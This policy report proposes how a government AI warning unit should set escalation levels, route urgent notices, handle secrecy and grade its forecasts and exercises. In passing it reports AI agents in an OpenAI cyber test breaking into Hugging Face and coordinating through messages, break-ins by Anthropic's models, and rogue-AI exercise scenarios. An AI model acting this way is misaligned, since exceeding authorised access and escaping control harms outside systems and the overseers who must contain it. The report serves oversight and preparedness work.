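*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should start an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels don't fill this gap well, since a deleted database and the Hugging Face break-in can both qualify for Level 4. China's guidelines for generative AI services define four levels of severity and treat prevention, early warning, response and recovery separately, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025). Severity is a sensible basis for incident response, but a warning unit also has to act on dangers that haven't caused harm yet.

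The levels below therefore depend mainly on the strength of the evidence and the time left. Several of the responses come from existing proposals for emergency preparedness.

| Level | Evidence | Who decides | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | A new sign that probably has an ordinary explanation | The warning officer | Interview the developer's researchers and look for related signs |
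| Review | A trigger has been reached, or a first check has sounded | A named senior official, by a deadline | Order more government testing and find out which safeguards are on |
| Restrict | An independent check has confirmed the danger | The head of government or a chosen deputy | Suspend the test or release for a short time, protect the weights and alert defenders |
| Emergency | Serious harm has begun or may be days away | The head of government | Halt work on the system, secure its weights and assemble experts within 48 hours |

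Wasil and colleagues wrote the 48-hour steps for a scenario in which a company's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly. They also suggest interviewing researchers at the top three to five developers about once a month, which would cost little and could begin before any alarm.

Wasil and colleagues worry that warnings could stall as they move up through government. A junior official might receive an alarming report and not know whom to call, or a senior official might not understand why a model that is good at AI research could threaten national security. They recommend flowcharts of what to do, phone numbers for people at AI companies and the firms that supply their computing power, and regular drills. RAND already runs exercises called Day After AGI, in which participants act as the President's top national security officials and recommend a response to an AI crisis.

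An urgent notice also needs a fast route. The United States set up CRITIC in 1959 to carry the most urgent intelligence to the President and other top officials. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that CRITIC cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour in its first year. As of 1979, any government official could write a message, but only the NSA could send it on, to all recipients at once. An AI unit could use the existing network and let the warning officer decide which notices to send.

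Warnings of theft require earlier action than the table suggests, because nobody can recall stolen weights. If an intelligence agency learns that a foreign service is recruiting someone at a frontier company, the company should tighten access to the weights while analysts are still checking the report. Published weights can't be recalled either, so a developer about to publish the weights of a dangerous model should also wait while analysts check the warning. A delay of a few days would do little harm compared with releasing such a model.

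The harder problem is legal authority. Officials may reach the step in a flowchart for halting a training run and find that no law lets them do it. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends contingency plans that would allow faster policy action. Such a plan should name the law that authorizes each step, or include a draft of the law Congress would have to pass. For incidents that cross borders, Chatham House suggests protocols that international organizations could activate without waiting for governments to agree.

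Every warning should expire unless the unit renews it. From 2002 to 2011, the United States had a color-coded terrorism alert that never fell below yellow, or "elevated," so people had little reason to look at it. The system that replaced it issues alerts with end dates.

### Secret and public warnings

Easterly wants her council's weekly assessment to be classified. Secrecy protects sources and companies' confidential information, and it avoids showing attackers what to try. It may also encourage companies to keep reporting. CNAS expects voluntary sharing to prove inadequate as companies come to have more to lose from transparency, and a company whose private report ends up in the news has a good reason to send less next time.

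Public warnings reach people who will never see a classified document, and they make delays visible. If the government had required AISI to publish its cyber estimate every quarter, AISI would have had to release the February figure on time or explain why it hadn't.

There is little direct evidence of how markets would react to an official AI warning. The closest case in recent years is the fall in Nvidia's share price after DeepSeek released R1, which shows that investors can react sharply to news about what a model can do. A government warning might also backfire if investors take "dangerously capable" to mean "ahead of its rivals" and give the company more money.

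Sarma and colleagues describe how forecasts can influence the events they predict. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, while pessimistic ones can make people complacent. Moore's Law began as an observation about computer chips and became a schedule that the industry tried to keep. If a government announced that the leading developer would reach a dangerous capability within a year, its competitors might treat that as their deadline. Naming the danger and the defenses needed against it would be safer than publishing one company's expected date.

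If a warning is kept secret, anyone who reads it could trade on it. American law already forbids federal employees from trading on nonpublic information, and the unit can make enforcement easier by recording who opened each warning. The unit should release public editions on dates fixed well in advance, as is done with official employment figures, because otherwise traders and politicians will look for a motive in the timing.

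The unit can set different disclosure rules for different documents. It could keep the log secret, publish the indicator report without company names, and release a summary of each scenario review while giving the full version to the relevant committees of Congress. An urgent notice should go first to the people who can reduce the danger, with a short unclassified paragraph that they can pass to hospitals or power companies. The unit could publish the notice once the danger has passed, or after a year at the latest, removing only what would still help an attacker or expose a source.

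If a public edition names a company, the company should get a day or two to correct factual errors, but not to negotiate the judgment. Zhang and colleagues note that under the EU's code of practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The unit could print a similar statement beside the company's name, though investors might ignore it.

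## Testing whether the warning function works

Each warning gives odds and a date, so a reviewer can later compare it with what happened. This is a better test than asking officials whether they find the unit useful, because people remember the dramatic warnings and forget the rest.

### What to measure

Suppose that over ten years a unit issues 20 warnings of specific events. Twelve of those events happen, and so do four others that it didn't warn of. The unit has warned of 12 of the 16 events that happened, or 75 percent, and 8 of its 20 warnings, or 40 percent, were false. A reviewer needs both figures because a unit could catch every event by warning of everything, or avoid false warnings by issuing none.

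The sample notice of 30 June can be scored, unlike a statement such as "AI agents may cause security problems," because it gives a 15 percent chance that agents will break into an outside company's systems by the end of July. If no break-in had occurred, calling the notice wrong would have been harsh, since it put the chance of that outcome at 85 percent. A reviewer can instead count every notice that includes a request for a decision as a warning, and grade the probabilities separately.

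The Brier score, a common way to grade probability forecasts, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50 percent gets 0.25. The agents did break in, so the notice, which gave a 15 percent chance, would have scored (1 − 0.15)², or 0.72. A notice giving a 2 percent chance would have scored 0.96. Events with a 15 percent chance do sometimes happen, so one bad score proves little, and reviewers should use the average over many forecasts.

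Urgent warnings are too rare to show whether a unit's probabilities are accurate. Even if warnings that a unit rates at 60 percent come true 60 percent of the time, there is about a one in six chance that four or fewer of the next ten will. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as a weakness of AI forecasting generally. A unit can build a record faster by also making small forecasts, such as next quarter's reading for each indicator. Twenty of these a quarter would give reviewers 80 a year.

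Reviewers should measure lead time from the moment the official opened the warning. For the June notice it would have been 11 days, long enough to stop a test but too short to pass a law, so reviewers should compare it with the time the response needed. Some warnings come too early. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* forecast in 2023 that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year. It marked the forecast as a miss and, although the forecast later came true, still maintains that a one-year limit should penalize early calls. A warning unit should be equally strict about its own dates but also record when the event happened, because a warning that was a year early may still have been useful.

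Reviewers also have to find out whether anyone acted, because the warning function has failed if an official ignores a good warning, even though the analysts have done their job. Six days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, CNAS, a Washington think tank, published *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026). A unit's log should make public appeals like this unnecessary by showing who received each warning, what they decided and why.

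Someone outside the unit should define in advance what counts as a real event. Otherwise, the analysts could choose a definition that excludes the events they missed. Old scores will also need correcting when incidents come to light months later, as the break-ins by Anthropic's models did.

### When a warning prevents the event

If a warning had led OpenAI to stop its cyber test on 30 June, the agents would probably never have broken into Hugging Face. But the company would have lost time on an important test, and the warning would have looked like a false alarm, because staff could reasonably have said that the agents had only been leaving each other messages.

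The rows of the table differ only in how the government responds. Each row has the same 20 warnings as before, 12 of which concern real dangers, and the same four other events that occur without a warning.

| Dangers officials prevent after a warning | Warnings that look false | Real events the unit seems to have caught |
|---|---|---|
| None of the 12 | 8 of 20 (40%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| 6 of the 12 | 14 of 20 (70%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
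| All 12 | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |

The analysts are equally good in all three rows, but they look worse as the government's response improves, so a legislature that saw only the bottom row would probably close the unit.

Governments and companies spent years and enormous sums repairing old software to fix the Year 2000 computer bug, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the danger had been exaggerated. Skeptics pointed out that countries such as Italy, which had prepared much less, also had few failures. That comparison is useful evidence, but there is usually no similar case to check a warning about one company's test against.

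The unit can reduce the problem by giving two probabilities, one if officials act and one if they don't. Reviewers would then grade only the forecast whose condition came true. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for a related reason, since an official can't tell from a single forecast of 20 percent whether any particular action would change it.

They can also investigate the danger after officials have stopped it. In the June case, they could have checked whether the agents had a way onto the internet, then rerun the test on a sealed network with a mock outside company. OpenAI has since measured how often its model attacks infrastructure under different safeguards, so such tests are feasible.

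Comparing these cases with warnings that officials ignored is less reliable, because officials tend to act on the most convincing ones.

A warning unit could inflate its record by claiming every quiet month as a success. Reviewers should therefore record a prevented event only if they find independent evidence that the danger was already developing. When they can't tell whether it was, they should publish a range for the share of warnings that were false, which would be 40 to 70 percent in the middle row.

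### The forecasting record of 2025 and 2026

No frontier AI warning unit has a record to examine, so the nearest substitute is the record of people who forecast AI progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert forecast 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33 percent by the time the institute published the results. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert was probably underestimating progress substantially. An earlier paper by the institute found similar underestimates on three other tests.

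The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader commented that the set had only 15, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecast of 14 percent was equivalent to about two. Earlier models had solved one each, though not all the same one, and three between them. Still, officials who had planned around the median would have expected to wait five years for a score that a model reached almost immediately. The median also doesn't show how much the superforecasters disagreed. A quarter of them expected at least 60 percent by 2030.

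"AI 2027," a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025. In the scenario, AI systems take over programming and then become far more capable than people, all during 2027. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It scored each measure by its pace relative to the scenario, so a measure that moved half as fast as predicted scored 50 percent. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at roughly 65 percent.

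The predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario had the best score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. METR's time horizons grew at 66 percent of the pace shown in the originally shared graph. That graph contained an error, and the time horizons grew at 104 percent of the pace of a central path from the scenario's model. A warning unit should always be graded on the version of a forecast that its readers saw.

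The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. The results were averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A plain average of all 15 would have been 75 percent.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put the pace at about 70 to 90 percent, coincidentally the same figure. The writers had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 ones about test scores, so the change from 65 to 75 percent of the scenario's pace doesn't show that progress sped up. They were open about this and about their misses, such as a national consolidation of Chinese AI projects that apparently hadn't happened, but they were still grading themselves. Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to check influential forecasts, and a warning unit needs the same kind of outside check.

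A development that "AI 2027" placed a year away would have taken 16 months at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, or a little over 18 at 65 percent, so a unit that planned around the scenario would have prepared four to six months too soon. That is usually less harmful than preparing years too late, but a unit can't correct its forecasts simply by assuming faster progress. In a separate survey about 2025, forecasters expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 percent by the end of the year, and it reached 81, but they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* advises forecasters as a group not to change their views much in response to overshooting.

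Neither of the two main forecasting records tests warning directly. The Forecasting Research Institute measured whether experts could predict a test score, and the AI Futures Project compared average AI progress with a scenario. Neither group had to identify a danger, get an official's attention in time or propose a decision. A team can be roughly right about the pace of AI and still have no warning to give about the next incident. The AI Futures Project knew that models could give people strong help with hacking, but in early 2026 it was still unsure how well they could hack alone, and a few months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

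### Exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people play officials and talk through an invented crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two on loss of control to test its working group's belief that policymakers knew too little about the subject, and concluded that the belief was correct.

*Responding to the Unknown* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) describes the exercise the institute ran on 8 April 2025 at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. Participants played agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, as well as foreign governments. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier company, then signs of foreign interference and hints that China might have built AGI. Peter Huang, a participant, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it. His remark is believable, but the institute published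 no scores, and the symposium included academics and company staff as well as officials. The institute doesn't appear to have published an account of the second exercise.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions of RAND's Day After AGI exercises, held in spring 2025, in which participants responded to a simulated cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Their preferred response depended on who was behind the attack. They thought an attack by China would be an act of war, whereas stopping a rogue AI system would require China's help, and they couldn't prepare for both at once. They learned only in the second half that AI agents were responsible. A warning unit should therefore tell officials early which explanations are still possible and which precautions make sense under all of them, such as isolating data centers that may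 be compromised.

The results may not show how a real government would behave. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and 11 of those were in the same session. The other 33 participants were analysts from RAND and other organizations.

The closest thing to a government test of the warning function is a set of table-top exercises that RAND Europe, Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed model for cyberattacks, and then a rival published the weights of an equally capable model. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report that without agreed thresholds, participants spent their time debating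 whether they faced a national crisis. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risk. Both problems are good reasons to agree on thresholds and arrange independent testing beforehand.

These exercises mostly tested the response to a crisis that had already begun. An exercise for a warning unit should start months earlier, with many ordinary reports and a few important ones. People invited to an AI crisis game know that a crisis is coming, so some exercises should end without one. Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* relays advice to choose the measures of success beforehand, such as response time and whether people alerted the right superiors. The unit could also send an unannounced test notice at night and time how long it takes to reach the named official.

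Test messages need clear labels. On 9 November 1979, someone mistakenly transmitted a recorded missile attack scenario beyond the headquarters of North American air defense. Officers found the mistake in less than six minutes, but fighters had already taken off, according to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*.

Even a well-designed exercise can't show whether analysts would notice a real danger, because its writer decides which signs exist and makes sure someone can find them. Players also risk nothing by acting. The European officials had to consider turning against a company their own government had funded, which is much easier when the company is fictional.

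### Signs that a unit is failing

A unit can have a respectable score and still be doing badly, especially in its early years, when it has few results to grade. Reviewers should look for five signs of trouble.

AI tests saturate within a year or two, so it is a bad sign if analysts never retire an indicator. Reviewers can ask when analysts last retired one, and whether any indicator has stayed at its ceiling for two quarters without being replaced.

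Unanswered reports are easy to count if every report names who must respond and by when. If officials miss more than, say, a quarter of their deadlines, the unit may be sending too many reports, or the officials may have stopped trusting it. Interviewing those officials should show which.

Vague wording is harder to detect because it makes a unit look accurate. In AXRP's podcast episode *50* (2026), Eli Lifland, who helped write "AI 2027," acknowledges that vague claims are more likely to prove true, but he thinks specific ones are still worth making. *2025 in AI predictions* gives a "mostly false" grade to Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year, with the caveat that the claim was difficult to judge. The same list includes a 60 percent forecast that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem in 2025,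 which plainly did not happen.

Reviewers can give a sample of warnings to two outsiders and ask them separately what would prove each warning wrong. If their answers differ, the wording is too vague. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* shows how to fix a vague claim. It defines Anthropic's prediction precisely enough to test, describes what should happen along the way if the prediction is right, and puts its probability at about 6 percent.

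If a unit depends on one company's data, that company can mislead it or cut it off. To test for this dependence, reviewers can remove each company's data in turn and see which judgments still hold, much as Britain's institute did with individual models when it estimated its cyber trend. Being misled is a realistic danger. One of the main findings of an Institute for Security and Technology survey of 111 national security experts was that the government can't verify what frontier companies say, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Respondents also worried that relying on the industry's expertise could let it capture its regulators.

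A long run without false alarms deserves suspicion too, since it probably means that the unit warns only when the danger is already obvious.

### When to review, change or close the unit

The intervals below are suggestions.

| When | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | Analysts | Record the result of every forecast that has come due |
| Quarterly | Warning officer | Retire stale indicators and follow up unanswered notices |
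| Twice a year | The unit and its readers | Hold an exercise and an unannounced test of the urgent route |
| Yearly | Outside reviewers | Publish the scores and investigate the worst miss and the costliest false alarm |
| Every three years | The legislature | Decide whether to keep, change or close the unit |

A review should also start within 60 days of a serious event that the unit missed. The reviewers should not work for a frontier company or for the officials who receive the warnings, because those officials may prefer to blame the unit for a warning they ignored.

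If reviewers find the same problem two years in a row, the government should have to fix its cause within six months. If the forecasts are poor, the unit needs new methods or new analysts. If the forecasts are good but arrive late, it needs better access to information or a faster route to officials. If they arrive on time and nobody responds, the government should consider moving the unit or giving its warnings to someone else, because replacing the analysts wouldn't help.

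The legislature should close the unit only if, after six years, its forecasts have been no better than a simple trend line or a free public forecasting site, and reviewers can't find an important decision that its warnings improved. By then reviewers would have several hundred small forecasts to judge, though probably only a handful of confirmed urgent warnings. One embarrassing false alarm would not be enough reason to close the unit. Nor would six years without a serious incident, since the warnings may have helped prevent one. The law should also require the government to name, before the unit closes, the official who will take over its warning duties.
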